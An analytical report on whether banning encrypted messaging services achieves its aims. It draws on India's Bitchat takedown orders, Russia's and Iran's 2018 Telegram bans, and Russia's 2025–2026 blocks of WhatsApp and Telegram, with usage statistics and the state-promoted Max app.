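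Jihadist groups have shown that they can make their own tools. In 2007 the Global Islamic Media Front, which produced propaganda for al-Qaeda, released an encryption program called *Asrar al-Mujahedeen*, and sympathisers went on developing it. Tuccille (2015), in *Ban Encryption?*, used it to argue that no amount of FBI pressure on Apple and Google would affect programmers who worked for terrorists. No foreign ban could have stopped the program, since its makers ignored the law.

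But people don't always use the tools that exist. Tuccille wrote 11 days after the Paris attacks of November 2015, when the evidence so far suggested that the attackers had used neither commercial nor home-made encryption. Fish reported that police traced the group's safe house through an unencrypted phone that they found in a bin. Both writers wanted to show that encryption was not to blame for the killings, but the same facts count against the fourth step of their own argument. A purpose-built program had existed for eight years and free strong encryption was available everywhere, yet men planning mass murder apparently didn't take the trouble to use either. This is one case, reported early, so it is weak evidence. Some drug traffickers went to much more trouble and bought specially encrypted phones.

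The argument also depends on whom the offender is writing to. Tuccille noted that Islamic State used Twitter and Telegram to reach mass audiences and that new accounts replaced the ones the companies closed, so "you'd have to kill the services entirely" to keep terrorists out. He objected that even this wouldn't cut them off from one another. Schneier and colleagues also distinguish the two kinds of contact, saying that a criminal might have to use an American product to talk to the world at large but could easily use a different one with accomplices. Neither statement gives a reason to think that someone who has lost a mass audience can rebuild it with free code.

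### Bitchat

Bitchat is an ambitious recent attempt to put a messenger beyond a government's reach. Jack Dorsey, co-founder of Twitter, wrote it with help from an AI coding tool and announced it in July 2025 as a weekend project. It works without accounts, phone numbers, an internet connection or a central server. Each phone finds others nearby over Bluetooth, a short-range radio, and messages pass from phone to phone in what is called a mesh. With an internet connection, the app can also send messages through Nostr, a network of independently run relay servers.

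People have turned to Bitchat mainly when governments restricted the internet. Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitchat Mesh App Defies India Cybercrime Notice* reports nearly 50,000 downloads in Nepal in a single day during the unrest of September 2025, a figure from one of the app's developers, known as Calle. Interest also jumped in Madagascar during protests later that month. In January 2026 Bitchat topped the app stores in Uganda, where the authorities had cut off the internet before an election, and use in Iran reportedly tripled during a shutdown, according to CoinGeek's *China orders Apple to take down Jack Dorsey Bitchat*, which cites a Reuters report and data from the research firm Apptopia.

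Even the threat of a restriction can lead people to download the app. Lausson (2026) reported in *Bitchat mesh* that it climbed the French App Store rankings in October 2026 after the politician Gabriel Attal called for cutting off social networks during riots.

India has gone furthest in trying to remove Bitchat's code. In July 2026 students protested in New Delhi over a leaked medical entrance exam. Mobile data was reportedly cut off around the demonstrations, and downloads of Bitchat surged. Late on 23 July the Indian Cybercrime Coordination Centre, part of the home ministry, ordered GitHub to disable three collections of the code within three hours. It threatened the company with criminal prosecution and the loss of its legal immunity for what users post, according to a statement by the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian campaign group, in The Wire's *Govt Blocking of BitChat’s Code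 on GitHub Unconstitutional and Authoritarian* (2026).

The agency's reasons sum up the case against such tools. According to Prokerala's *Govt directs GitHub to remove Bitchat repositories citing security concerns* (2026), the agency wrote that Bitchat's design made it much harder for police to intercept messages and identify who sent them, and that people could use it to organise violent protests, spread misinformation and plan crimes. It also objected that the app kept working during lawful shutdowns. Calle reposted part of the notice as a favourable review. Sinha (2026), in *BitChat-Github Takedown Shows India Redrawing Its Perimeter of Online Control*, saw the order as new because India was now using its takedown powers against a program's code.

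The order did very little to withdraw the code. GitHub said it was still giving the account owners a chance to appeal and that "no take down has been done so far", according to The Tech Trace's *The Indian govt's crackdown on Bluetooth-enabled messaging apps that wasn't?* The education writer Stephen Downes later wrote that GitHub had complied. Even if it did, removing the code would have made little difference, because users had already put copies elsewhere, including on Radicle, a code-sharing network with no central owner. Bitcoin Magazine, which openly supports Bitchat, declared victory and wrote that the app "self-replicates" once people have it.

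Ten weeks later the government turned to the app stores. On 3 October Dorsey posted a notice from Apple, which had removed Bitchat from its Indian store at the IT ministry's demand (The New Indian Express, *Apple pulls offline messaging app Bitchat from India store*, 2026). Senjo's *India orders removal of Jack Dorsey's Bitchat app from stores* (2026) found that the app was also missing from Google's store. Officials told reporters that an app that let anyone pass messages over Bluetooth was a law-and-order concern and had to be removed (The Hitavada, *Bitchat's removal*, 2026).

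### What a replacement still needs

Dorsey's code was free, public and widely copied, and its author was famous. The things it still lacked, or could lose, show fairly well how a messaging service differs from code.

A banned service's users are the hardest part of it to replace. If a random 10% of the population installs a particular new app after a ban, only 1% of all pairs of people (0.1 × 0.1) can write to each other on it. Friends and families do better than this because they move together, but a swindler who messages strangers can reach only one person in ten. Bitchat's daily users passed 330,000 at the peak of the July protests, according to figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower cited by Bitcoin Magazine. Even if all of them were in India, they would equal only about 0.2% of the 150 million people who had used Telegram there.

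Most encrypted messengers also need servers. Signal's method needs one so that Alice can fetch Bob's numbers while his phone is off. Developers who use the MLS standard have to supply two services themselves, one to deliver messages and one to confirm that a key belongs to a given person. Network operators can block both. Bitchat avoids servers only over Bluetooth, where each hop between phones covers tens of metres. That suits a crowd in a square, but a message to another city needs either an unbroken chain of phones or the internet, which governments tend to switch off.

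India's order had some force over distribution. Downes (2026), in *bitchat*, accepted that the code had survived but observed that the app stores are centralised and that "the phone itself is a controlled platform", unlike most computers. Android users can pass Bitchat's installation file directly to a phone nearby, which helps in India because most phones there run Android. iPhone owners mostly depend on Apple, which has removed Bitchat in China as well. Islam, in *Apple Removes Dorsey’s Bitchat From China App Store Over Rules*, reported that China's internet regulator had ruled that the app broke the rules for services able to shape opinion or mobilise people. Passing files from phone to phone keeps an app available to people who already want it, but it is a slow way to reach those who have never heard of it.

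An AI tool had made it possible to write Bitchat in a weekend, but the first version failed at one of the main things a secure messenger has to do, which is confirm who the user is talking to. Within days of its release, the security researcher Alex Radocea showed that an attacker could pose as one of a user's trusted contacts, because the app didn't properly check who a key belonged to. Dorsey added a warning that nobody outside the project had reviewed its security. The developers then rebuilt the private messages on Noise, an established public design.

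*Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate*, by two officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, lists what users implicitly rely on a large provider for (Levy and Robinson, 2018). These include decent code, independent checks on the critical parts, development networks that outsiders can't tamper with, and protection of the signing keys that prove an update is genuine. Free code by itself includes none of this. Signal does all of it, but it is a service with a staff and a budget, and a government can block it.

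### The argument from defaults

Police and intelligence officials argue that most people use whatever came with the phone or whatever their friends have, and that offenders mostly do the same. What a popular product does by default then matters more than what experts could do with free code. James Comey, then director of the FBI, made this argument in his "Going Dark" speech at the Brookings Institution in October 2014. He complained that Apple and Google were about to encrypt the contents of phones by default.

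Levy and Robinson proposed that a provider, on a properly authorised request, should silently add an investigator to a suspect's chat. The provider usually decides which devices belong to which person, so it could add one more and suppress the notice that someone has joined. The messages would stay end-to-end encrypted, but the investigator would receive them too. Levy and Robinson expected the public to find out about the arrangement, but did "not expect criminals to simply move", because these services are so widespread and so hard to match.

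They gave no data for this, but some evidence supports it. American browsers with 40-bit keys stayed in wide use in the 1990s although stronger free software existed. The blog post *Encryption*, though on the other side of the debate, says governments had until recently enjoyed a golden age of surveillance because few people thought they needed strong encryption and it wasn't easy to use, even though it was available. By 2015 the methods had been public for about 40 years. The change came when companies built them into products and switched them on. Zimmermann's own example of something irreversible is WhatsApp's two billion users, but their encryption depends on one company, which writes the app and could change it in an update.

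In an open letter that appears in Privacy International's *Ghosts in Your Machine* (2019), an international group of companies, researchers and campaigners called Levy and Robinson's plan a serious threat to cybersecurity and human rights. The ability to hide a participant from an app's users is dangerous, whoever is meant to control it. In *Evaluating the GCHQ Exceptional Access Proposal*, Schneier (2019) wrote that practically everyone working in computer security believes that adding eavesdropping features makes a system fundamentally less secure.

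That dispute concerns access to a service that stays open, and the argument from defaults applies differently to a ban. Under Levy and Robinson's plan, the police benefit from inertia because offenders stay on a familiar app rather than go to the trouble of leaving. A ban removes that app, so everyone has to switch, including criminals who would otherwise have stayed. Most of them will presumably go wherever everyone else goes. If that is another app with end-to-end encryption, the police have gained nothing and may have lost their working relationship with the old company. The argument from defaults supports a ban only if the new default is easier to police than the old one.

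### Other routes to evidence

The other reply to Comey was that the police needed encrypted messages less than he suggested. *Don't Panic*, a report from Harvard's Berkman Center in February 2016, argued that metadata would remain available, that household devices with cameras and microphones would create new evidence, and that end-to-end encryption was unlikely to become universal because most communications companies made money from data they could read. The last forecast held up poorly for messaging, as WhatsApp finished encrypting its service that same year.

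Zimmermann made his version of the argument by asking his audience to imagine a large high-definition screen with a few dead pixels, and the FBI complaining that it was "going dark". He said Britain alone has tens of millions of cameras. The image fairly describes the total amount of information, but the missing information might be what shows the crime. An investigator who knows that two suspects exchanged 40 messages on the night of a murder would still want to read them.

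In *Encryption Workarounds* (2018), Schneier and the law professor Orin Kerr list six ways investigators can get around encryption. They can find the key, guess it, or compel someone to give it up. They can also exploit a flaw in the software, read the messages while the device is unlocked, or look for another copy, such as a cloud backup. None of these works every time, and some need skills or money that a local police force doesn't have.

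Hacking is the most contested of them. Fish thought it arguably better than backdoors, since it affects the target and leaves everyone else's security alone. Levy and Robinson disagreed, arguing that police who rely on hacking need a stock of unrepaired flaws, while the public interest is in reporting flaws so that companies can fix them. They also argued that government demand feeds a shady market open to anyone with cash. This is a good objection to relying on hacking alone, but a weaker one to using it occasionally against serious suspects.

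These workarounds suit an investigation with a suspect and a device, but they help much less against a public channel or a mass fraud, where encryption is seldom the main obstacle.

### What this means for a ban

The genie argument shows that a government cannot take back the knowledge of how to encrypt, and India's order to GitHub suggests that it can't take back popular code either. A small group that cares enough will always be able to write in secret, unless it lives in the police state that May had in mind. Anyone who defends a ban as a way to deny encryption to terrorists probably can't answer this objection.

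Banning a service may still have an effect, because many offenders need victims, recruits or customers, and free encryption code doesn't provide them. A ban also doesn't take encryption away from all law-abiding people, since they can use a VPN or move to another app like anyone else.

How much a ban achieves depends heavily on what people do next. If they fall back on ordinary calls and text messages, police, criminals and foreign spies can all obtain more than before. Zimmermann raised the danger of foreign spying in 2023, when he argued that Europe needed end-to-end encryption because Chinese companies had built so much of its mobile network. If people move from WhatsApp to Signal, the police will find less, because Signal keeps almost no metadata. If they keep using the banned app through a VPN, their messages are as private as before.

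## Russia and Iran, 2018: two bans on Telegram

In April 2018 Russia and Iran banned Telegram within three weeks of each other. Russian network operators never managed to block the service, and the government lifted the ban two years later. Iranian operators did block direct access, and still do, but most users stayed, and tens of millions of people kept using Telegram through VPNs and similar tools.

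### The demand for keys

Pavel Durov, Telegram's founder, had to sell his stake in VKontakte, Russia's counterpart to Facebook, in 2014 after refusing to give the Federal Security Service (FSB) information about political activists, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). He moved abroad and ran Telegram from there.

Russia's ban grew out of the Yarovaya law, a 2016 anti-terrorism law that required internet companies to help the FSB decrypt messages. *The Telegram ban* (Ermoshina and Musiani, 2021), a peer-reviewed study that draws on 23 interviews with Russian engineers, network operators, journalists and activists, reports that on 14 July 2017 the FSB demanded the keys to all messages on Telegram. The FSB was investigating the St Petersburg metro bombing of April 2017 and also wanted the secret chats and account details of six suspected organisers.

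Telegram replied that it couldn't comply, because it never has the keys to secret chats. It would have had to redesign the app so that phones sent their keys to a server. In April 2018 Telegram's lawyer published a photo of a letter from Durov to the head of the FSB, accompanied by two metal keys.

This was a good answer for secret chats but not for ordinary ones, because Telegram holds the keys to ordinary chats. Its lawyers therefore overstated the case when they told the FSB that the company had "absolutely no possibility" of getting the information needed to decrypt messages. Durov had a better argument, which was about scale. He wrote that a request for the data of a few terrorists would not have violated the constitution, but that universal keys would give the FSB unlimited access to everyone's messages.

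A court had already fined Telegram 800,000 roubles. In March 2018 the company lost a case it had brought against the FSB and got 15 days to hand over the information. On 13 April the Tagansky District Court in Moscow ordered the ban with immediate effect, and operators began blocking Telegram three days later.

### Eighteen million addresses

Telegram had prepared for the ban by moving part of its service to rented servers at Amazon and Google. Whenever Roskomnadzor, the Russian communications regulator, blocked an address, Telegram switched to another. The regulator then blocked whole ranges of addresses, about 18 million in all. Leonid Evdokimov, an engineer who analysed the blocks, found that Telegram was using only 18 of the three million blocked Amazon addresses.

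The block on Telegram also disrupted other companies' services. In the last two weeks of April, Russians had trouble reaching YouTube, Google Translate and the Google system that delivers notifications to phones. VKontakte and Yandex, two of the largest Russian internet services, also had outages. The World's *Russian authorities want to ban Telegram in the country* lists retailers, online games and Viber among those affected. Viber was one of the messaging apps officials had been recommending as a replacement for Telegram.

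Roskomnadzor's hotline received more than 46,000 complaints, and about 150 organisations took legal action over the damage. One real estate company put its losses at five million roubles after ten days without a website. *Platform Surveillance and Resistance in Iran and Russia* (Akbari and Gabdulhakov, 2019) cites a newspaper estimate of $2 billion in business losses, but the newspaper published it on the eleventh day of the blocking, so it can only be a rough guess.

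Many small and medium-sized operators didn't seriously try to carry out the order. Roskomnadzor checked on them with a device called Revizor, which tested whether banned sites were unreachable. Ermoshina and Musiani found that some operators set up a "sandbox", a separate part of the network that made banned sites appear blocked to Revizor while customers could still use Telegram. One maker of filtering equipment openly advertised a way to "make Roskomnadzor believe you block things, while actually you don't". As a result, Russians could often open Telegram without a VPN.

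A deputy head of Roskomnadzor blamed Google and Amazon, saying they knew exactly which addresses Telegram was using and could have isolated them. He had a point, because Telegram's method worked only as long as the cloud companies let it keep changing addresses. Durov publicly thanked them for doing so.

### Russia gives up

Telegram had about 14 million users in Russia just before the ban. By May 2020 it had at least 30 million, according to Durov, who had an interest in reporting a high number. The independent research company Mediascope put the monthly audience at 94 million by the end of 2025, which leaves little doubt that the audience grew.

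Telegram gained users at roughly the same pace after the ban as before it. Akbari and Gabdulhakov cite a rise from 3 million users to 10 million in the year to September 2017, before there was any ban. The rise from 14 million to 30 million in the 26 months after March 2018 works out at about 7.4 million a year. Some observers concluded that the ban had advertised Telegram, and Re: Russia's *Following The Ayatollah*, a February 2026 analysis of both bans, states that Telegram's growth accelerated. The available figures don't really support this. Percentage growth slowed considerably, though it tends to slow anyway as a service gets bigger. The ban clearly didn't shrink Telegram's audience, but it's impossible to tell from these numbers whether it helped or held the service back.

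The government lifted the ban in June 2020. The communications ministry said that blocking Telegram was technically impossible and that the company had agreed to block particular channels connected with terrorism or drug sales. Neither reason involved the keys that had started the dispute. Telegram had also been deleting such material since before the ban, and by June 2017 it had removed almost 5,000 chats and channels that allegedly belonged to terrorist groups. The members of parliament who proposed a bill to unblock Telegram pointed out that state agencies had relied on it during the pandemic.

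Russia had justified the ban as a way to fight terrorism. State television had called Telegram the main tool for recruiting terrorists and linked it to the metro bombing. But almost all users kept access to the app, so the ban could hardly have hindered terrorists by cutting them off from it. In the rough accounting above, e, the share of the harm that gets past the block, was probably close to 1. Any fall in terrorism during those two years would need another explanation, and neither of the two peer-reviewed studies connects the ban to a change in attacks.

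Russia's ban also did not test the argument about displacement, because nobody there had to switch apps. Durov may have been right when he said in 2015 that the Islamic State group would switch to another app if its communications stopped being secure. The authorities cited terrorism again when they began restricting Telegram for a second time in 2025, and Durov now faces criminal charges in Russia of aiding terrorist activity, according to Human Rights Watch (2026).

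### Iran's order

Telegram gained much of its Iranian audience because of an earlier ban. Iran had blocked most foreign social networks after the protests of 2009. When a court blocked Viber in 2014 over alleged links to Israel, millions of people moved to Telegram. By early 2018 an estimated 40 million Iranians, about half the population, were using it. Telegram had about 678,000 channels in Persian, and people used it for news, shopping, work and debate as well as private messages.

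Iran's authorities first tried to control Telegram. In May 2016 the Supreme Council of Cyberspace, which sets the country's internet policy, gave foreign messaging services a year to move their servers into Iran. Durov refused. Reformist candidates campaigned heavily on Telegram in the elections of 2016 and 2017, which made conservatives more hostile to it.

Protests spread across Iran in late December 2017. People used Telegram to organise them, and some channels encouraged violence. The government blocked the app for about two weeks. Durov wrote at the time that the block followed Telegram's "public refusal to shut down" peaceful protest channels (The Washington Times, 2018).

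Iran's judiciary permanently banned Telegram on 30 April 2018. Iran accused the service of fomenting armed uprising and social unrest, according to GZERO Media. The judiciary had also claimed that Islamic State attackers used it to coordinate their 2017 assault on parliament. President Hassan Rouhani and his communications minister opposed the ban, but the judiciary ordered operators to block Telegram completely, even for people using VPNs. The operators were unable to do so.

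Officials had been preparing the public for weeks. Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei's office closed his Telegram channel and directed his followers to domestic apps such as Soroush, made by a company affiliated with the state broadcaster. The government also barred its offices from using foreign messaging apps for official business.

### What Kargar and McManamen measured

In *Censorship and Collateral Damage*, Kargar and McManamen followed the first months of the ban using data from Psiphon, a free circumvention tool made in Canada. During the two-week block that winter, the number of Iranians using Psiphon had jumped from its usual level to a peak of 14 million a day, about a third of the country's internet users. Re: Russia wrongly places this peak after the April ban. On 1 May, the first full day of the ban, eight million Iranians used Psiphon, and a million downloaded TelegramDR, a version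 of Telegram with Psiphon built in.

Most of that rush didn't last. In June about 3.5 million people a day were using Psiphon, compared with 2.2 million before the ban. Some of those who stopped using it may have given up on Telegram, but many had probably moved to other tools. On 27 May Telegram was the most used app in Iran, and two of the top five were VPNs.

In mid-May the communications ministry began to attack the circumvention tools. When a browser opens a secure connection, the technical details of its first message form a recognisable pattern. Psiphon disguised its traffic by copying the patterns of common browsers. From 14 May Iranian filters rejected several of these patterns, including that of Chrome, the country's most popular browser. Psiphon could automatically try a different pattern but Chrome could not, so the filter disrupted ordinary Chrome users more than Psiphon users.

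The ministry also blocked foreign data centres and cloud services that Iranian businesses used. A hundred technology specialists and entrepreneurs wrote to Rouhani about the damage. The pressure also slowed Psiphon for some users. Most still connected in under ten seconds, but waits of one to three minutes became much more common.

Two months into the ban, daily views of posts on public Persian channels were down by about 30% and recovering. Views would also fall if people kept using Telegram but opened it less often. The communications minister estimated in late May that only a million people had deleted the app.

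Some users in Iran who got round the ban could have exposed more to the state than they had before it. Two apps, Hotgram and Golden Telegram, offered access to Telegram without a VPN by passing the traffic through servers in Iran. A conservative member of parliament later said that a security organisation ran them. Akbari and Gabdulhakov note that many less technical users joined, and Kargar and McManamen report that Golden Telegram had possible backdoors.

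### Iranian use since 2018

The best series of surveys comes from the Iranian Students Polling Agency (ISPA), which belongs to a state-owned news agency. RFE/RL's *Iran's Social-Media Struggles Laid Bare By Telegram And Cleric's Viral Moment* gives ISPA's early results as quoted in Iranian media, and Iran International's *State-backed poll shows most Iranian students use foreign social media* gives its most recent figure for Telegram. Between those surveys, GAMAAN, a group in the Netherlands that polls Iranians online, got a much higher result.

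| Date | Pollster | Share using Telegram |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018, before the ban | ISPA | 59.5% |
| June 2018 | ISPA | about 47% |
| February–March 2019 | ISPA | 56% |
| Summer 2023 | GAMAAN | 80%, of whom just over half used it often |
| September 2024 | ISPA | 39.3% |

The first two rows fit another ISPA finding from June 2018, that 79% of Telegram's users had stayed, since 79% of 59.5% is 47%. The ban therefore reduced Telegram's users by about a fifth at first, but Telegram made up most of that loss within a year.

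The later figures are harder to reconcile. People who answer an online poll about life in Iran are probably more likely than average to use foreign apps, which would push GAMAAN's number up. People may not want to tell a state pollster that they use a banned app, which would push ISPA's number down. Even so, ISPA's figures fell by about a third between 2018 and 2024. The ban may explain part of the fall, but Instagram had also become more popular than Telegram despite being blocked itself. ISPA put Instagram at 56% in September 2024.

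In 2026 Durov said Telegram had 50 million users in Iran. He was again defending Telegram against a Russian block and citing Iran as proof that bans fail, so he had an interest in a high figure. ISPA's 39.3%, applied to roughly 65 million adults, would give about 25 million. The true number could well lie between the two, and even 25 million is a very large audience for a service that has been illegal for years.

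The state-approved apps did badly for years. Officials claimed that Soroush had 20 million or even 35 million users, but in 2021 an official at the National Cyberspace Centre admitted that only about 2.2 million of the app's 12.2 million accounts were active. That year, ISPA found that just 1.8% of Iranians used only domestic social media, according to Iran International's *Less than two percent of Iranians use only domestic social media*.

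That has since changed. Filterwatch's *A Fraying Connection* (2026) reports an ISPA survey of 4,060 people from June 2026, in which 24% of users relied only on domestic platforms and 71.5% still used foreign ones. Filterwatch, which campaigns against Iranian censorship, calls the attempt to move people to domestic platforms a failure. It has failed for most users, but a rise from almost nobody to a quarter is considerable, even if the two surveys asked somewhat different questions. The rise followed a block on WhatsApp from September 2022 to December 2024 and long shutdowns of the international internet in 2026, so it can't all be attributed to the Telegram ban.

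Staying on foreign platforms takes money and time. In the 2026 survey, 74.4% of users relied on circumvention tools, and 6% spent more than a million tomans (about $5.30) a month on them. Habibinia (2026) reported in *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* that users found Instagram and TikTok extremely difficult to reach even through various VPNs.

### Why only one block held

Volunteers' tests show that Iranians needed a tool to get around the block on Telegram, while many Russians could reach it without one. In Iran, OONI's data show the blocking starting on 30 April 2018 and becoming consistent across operators by 6 May. A few tests still got through in June, perhaps because of mistakes in the filters. OONI's *Iran blocked WhatsApp amid war with Israel* confirms that Telegram was still blocked in 2025.

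Part of the difference is who controls the connections. In Iran, a state company, the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company, filters traffic before passing bandwidth on to the operators that serve the public, so an operator that dislikes a ban has little chance to ignore it. Russia depended on many separate operators to carry out the order, and some quietly worked against it.

Iran was also better equipped. It had spent years building filters and already used deep packet inspection. Russia's regulator still relied mostly on lists of addresses, which were of little use against a service that kept changing its addresses.

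Iran was willing to tolerate more damage than Russia. It had built a National Information Network that keeps local services running when international connections fail. Russian companies relied heavily on Amazon and Google and, as the director of one civil society organisation acknowledged, often had no domestic alternative. Akbari and Gabdulhakov add that the Russian government was wary of provoking mass protests. About 12,500 people attended a rally for Telegram in Moscow on 30 April 2018, and the ban united political groups that agreed on little else.

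Roskomnadzor's embarrassing failure to block Telegram in 2018 led to a 2019 law that required Russian operators to install deep packet inspection equipment. Re: Russia traces the much stronger blocking of recent years back to that failure.

### Why people stayed

In both countries, people's contacts were already on Telegram. *Russia’s Ban on Telegram Has Politicized the Workspace Overnight* (Pertsev, 2018) describes chat groups for work, blocks of flats and hobbies that had nothing to do with politics until somebody posted instructions for getting round the ban. Moving a group of neighbours to another app takes more effort than installing a VPN, and members also liked Telegram's features.

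Officials made the ban look optional. The state bank Sberbank, which used Telegram for internal communication, sent its staff instructions on evading the block. A deputy communications minister said he used a VPN. Pertsev found it striking that even a warning about the Islamic State group failed to persuade people, since Russians had usually accepted restrictions in the name of fighting terrorism. In Iran, when a cleric mentioned on state television that he used Telegram, the presenter burst out laughing and reminded him that it was blocked.

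Trust also mattered, though it had little to do with encryption. Russian users told Ermoshina and Musiani that they trusted Durov because of his quarrel with the state, and the ban strengthened his reputation for opposing it. Iranians had reason to distrust the alternatives. Critics of Soroush warned that it exposed private messages and the names of channel members, and its administrators reportedly created accounts with citizens' phone numbers without asking them. People have good reason to keep using a banned app when the government promotes a replacement that it can read.

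### Unrest after the Iranian ban

The Iranian ban was more likely than the Russian one to reduce the harm the government named. It cut use for a while and added cost and delay for everyone who stayed, but it did not prevent large protests. Iranians protested across the country in 2022, after the death of Mahsa Amini, a young woman in the custody of the morality police, and again in early 2026. Re: Russia quotes Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, as finding in 2024 that Telegram was still a key platform for coordinating protests.

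The protests might have been larger without the ban. Surveys and measurements of Telegram use can't settle this, because the ban covered the whole country and left no comparable region where people could still use the app freely. Whether Iranians protest also depends on prices, killings by the police and much else unrelated to messaging. There is no evidence here that the ban reduced unrest, and some evidence that the authorities didn't think it was enough. In January 2026 they cut off the international internet altogether, and heise online's *Irans Vizepräsident erklärt Internetsperren für gescheitert* (2026) reports that they did this both during the mass protests and in the first weeks of the war that followed.

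In September 2026 Iran's first vice-president, Mohammad Reza Aref, said that restricting internet access was not an effective solution. Vesti.az's *Власти Ирана раскритиковали блокировки интернета* quotes him as saying that filtering undermines the state's dominance over security and that Iran had felt the consequences in its recent wars. People who install a VPN to open Telegram usually send the rest of their phone's traffic through it too, so the ban had led millions of Iranians to hide much more than their messages from the state.

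## Russia, 2025–2026: blocking WhatsApp and Telegram to stop phone fraud

In August 2025 Russia's communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, began disrupting voice calls on WhatsApp and Telegram, saying it aimed to stop fraud. By April 2026 it had almost completely blocked both services. This block worked much better than the 2018 one, and use of both apps fell, although tens of millions of people still open them. Reported fraud losses also fell from late 2025. But banks introduced several strong anti-fraud measures in the same months, and in 2024 messaging apps had accounted for only about 16% of fraudsters' approaches to the public.

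### From voice calls to whole services

In October 2024 the head of Roskomnadzor, Andrey Lipov, said that nobody would be able to make calls through a foreign app until its owner complied with Russian law. In the second week of August 2025, calls on WhatsApp and Telegram started to fail or break up. On 13 August Roskomnadzor confirmed that it was responsible and said it was restricting nothing else in the apps, according to Mediazona's *No country for calls* (2025).

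That lasted about two months. Mediazona's *Behind the curtain* (2026), a guide to Russian censorship by the same independent news outlet, reports that by October Roskomnadzor was restricting both services completely in southern regions. By late November it was slowing WhatsApp across the country. In February 2026 the authorities removed WhatsApp's domains from the national domain name system, along with those of YouTube and Facebook. This added little. Mediazona looked up 10,000 popular domains and found that the authorities had already used other means to block most of those missing from the system.

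Roskomnadzor announced tighter restrictions on Telegram on 10 February. In the first ten days of April, only 5% of attempts to reach the service without a VPN succeeded, a record low, according to *Russia blocks Telegram and cracks down on VPNs*, an analysis by OSW, a Polish state research institute.

In 2018 Telegram evaded blocking by changing addresses, and many network operators quietly helped its users. Neither worked this time. Every operator now has deep packet inspection equipment that only Roskomnadzor controls, and it can recognise a messaging service at any address. Magistrates in Moscow and St Petersburg have fined operators that let traffic bypass the equipment. The system can't always handle the volume of traffic, so blocked services sometimes become reachable. The government plans to increase its capacity two and a half times by 2030, at a cost of about $186 million.

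The authorities also tried to stop people from using VPNs to get around the blocks. In mid-April more than 20 large Russian websites, including the public services portal, the state bank Sberbank and the main online shops, began turning away visitors who were using a VPN. The digital ministry had threatened that companies that refused to do this would lose the tax and other privileges of accredited IT companies. It also told mobile operators to charge extra for international traffic above 15 gigabytes a month. Mediazona expected VPN detection to have limited success, since apps can't easily detect a VPN on an iPhone and Android users can choose apps to exclude from the VPN.

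### Max

The government promoted a domestic app while it restricted the foreign ones. VK, the company behind VKontakte, launched Max in March 2025. It combines messaging with payments, government services and digital identity documents, much like China's WeChat. President Putin signed a decree on a national messenger in June, and from September every new phone sold in Russia had to come with Max installed. In December parliament required the managers of apartment buildings outside Moscow to use Max to communicate with residents. Schools and universities threatened students who refused to install it.

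Max also had an advantage during the mobile internet shutdowns that the authorities impose in many regions, officially because of Ukrainian drones. It is on the list of approved services that are supposed to keep working.

Many people who installed Max did not trust it. The news outlet Faridaily spoke to about a dozen officials and state company employees, who described colleagues buying separate phones for the app. In March 2026 a technical analysis on the Russian programmers' site Habr found that the Android version had been testing since January whether a phone could reach Telegram, WhatsApp and other services. The app sent the results to Max's servers, together with the user's real IP address and whether a VPN was on. Max's press office denied this and said the app needed the address for voice calls. Mediazona called that misleading, because the technology Max uses for calls doesn't need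 a separate address check and most of the tested domains were unrelated to calling.

### The official reasons and the critics' account

The Russian regulator Roskomnadzor said in August 2025 that Telegram and WhatsApp had become the "main voice services used for deceit and extortion" and for drawing Russians into sabotage and terrorism. It offered to restore calls if the companies obeyed Russian law, including by giving investigators information about mass fraud and planned attacks, according to The Record's *Russia curbs WhatsApp, Telegram calls to counter cybercrime*. In February 2026 it accused Telegram of breaking the law and failing to protect personal data.

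There was a reasonable argument for restricting calls on messaging apps to push fraudsters back to the phone network, where operators have a better chance of catching them. Russia's central bank had pointed out in *Каждый пятый мошенник использует в своих схемах мессенджеры* (2024) that mobile operators filter suspicious calls and messaging apps don't. A caller on an app can also hide the number and display a bank's name and logo. The government had already banned calls from the internet to ordinary phone numbers, and the central bank then saw fraudsters becoming more active on messaging apps, where it found them hard to stop.

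WhatsApp replied that the government wanted to push people onto less secure services so that it could watch them. Russian law gives this claim some support, since operators must record phone conversations, keep the recordings for six months and hand them to the security services on request. They must also keep records of who called whom for three years. A call made over the mobile network instead of WhatsApp therefore loses end-to-end encryption and is stored where the state can access it. Roskomsvoboda, a Russian digital rights group, saw the restrictions as a heavy-handed attempt to promote state-run platforms. OSW argued that Putin and the security services regard cutting Russians off from independent information as a guarantee of the regime's survival.

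Russian Forbes and the journalist Ksenia Sobchak reported that the four largest mobile operators had lobbied the government to block calls on foreign apps, hoping to win back revenue from ordinary phone calls.

The timing suggests that fraud wasn't the only motive. On 13 November 2025, the central bank published its figures for the first quarter affected by the call restrictions. Roskomnadzor had already been restricting both services in the south for weeks, so unless it had unpublished data, it didn't wait to find out whether stopping calls had been enough. Fraud could still have been a reason to go beyond calls, since the central bank had reported that fraudsters also used messaging apps to send malware and forged documents. But that doesn't easily explain why the measure also cut off news channels with millions of readers, or why the replacement app checks for VPNs.

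### How far use fell

The Moscow Times' *WhatsApp Still Russia's Most Widely Used Messenger Despite Video Call Restrictions* gives monthly and daily audience figures for August 2025, when the restrictions had just begun. Meduza's *Kommersant: foreign messaging app audience in Russia grew 26%* gives monthly audience figures for June 2026 from the research company Mediascope.

| Service | Monthly users, August 2025 | Daily users, August 2025 | Monthly users, June 2026 |
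|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | 97 million | 82 million | 63.5 million |
| Telegram | 91 million | 68 million | 75.7 million |
| Max | 32.2 million | 7 million | 86.2 million |

WhatsApp lost about a third of its monthly audience over these ten months and Telegram about a sixth. Most of Telegram's decline followed the near-total block in April. In January 2026 Telegram still had 96 million monthly users and WhatsApp had 89.4 million, according to CNews' *Впервые с начала блокировок число российских пользователей WhatsApp рвануло вверх* (2026). OSW, citing Mediascope, put Telegram's loss in the whole first quarter at about 1.5%, so neither the call restrictions nor the February slowdown reduced its monthly audience much.

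Daily use fell much further. BFM.ru's *Охваты Telegram и WhatsApp падают, а Instagram и Discord — растут* (2026) reports that Telegram's daily reach halved between January and May. Monthly reach can stay level despite such a fall. Suppose ten people open an app every day, and a block then makes it so tiresome to reach that each of them opens it only every other day. The monthly audience is still ten, but the average daily audience drops from ten to five.

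In August 2025 about 75% of Telegram's monthly users opened it on a typical day. If its daily audience then halved from roughly that level to 34 million, that share would have fallen to about 45%, based on the June monthly audience. This estimate is rough because the January daily figure may have been different, but it suggests that most users kept Telegram while many stopped relying on it.

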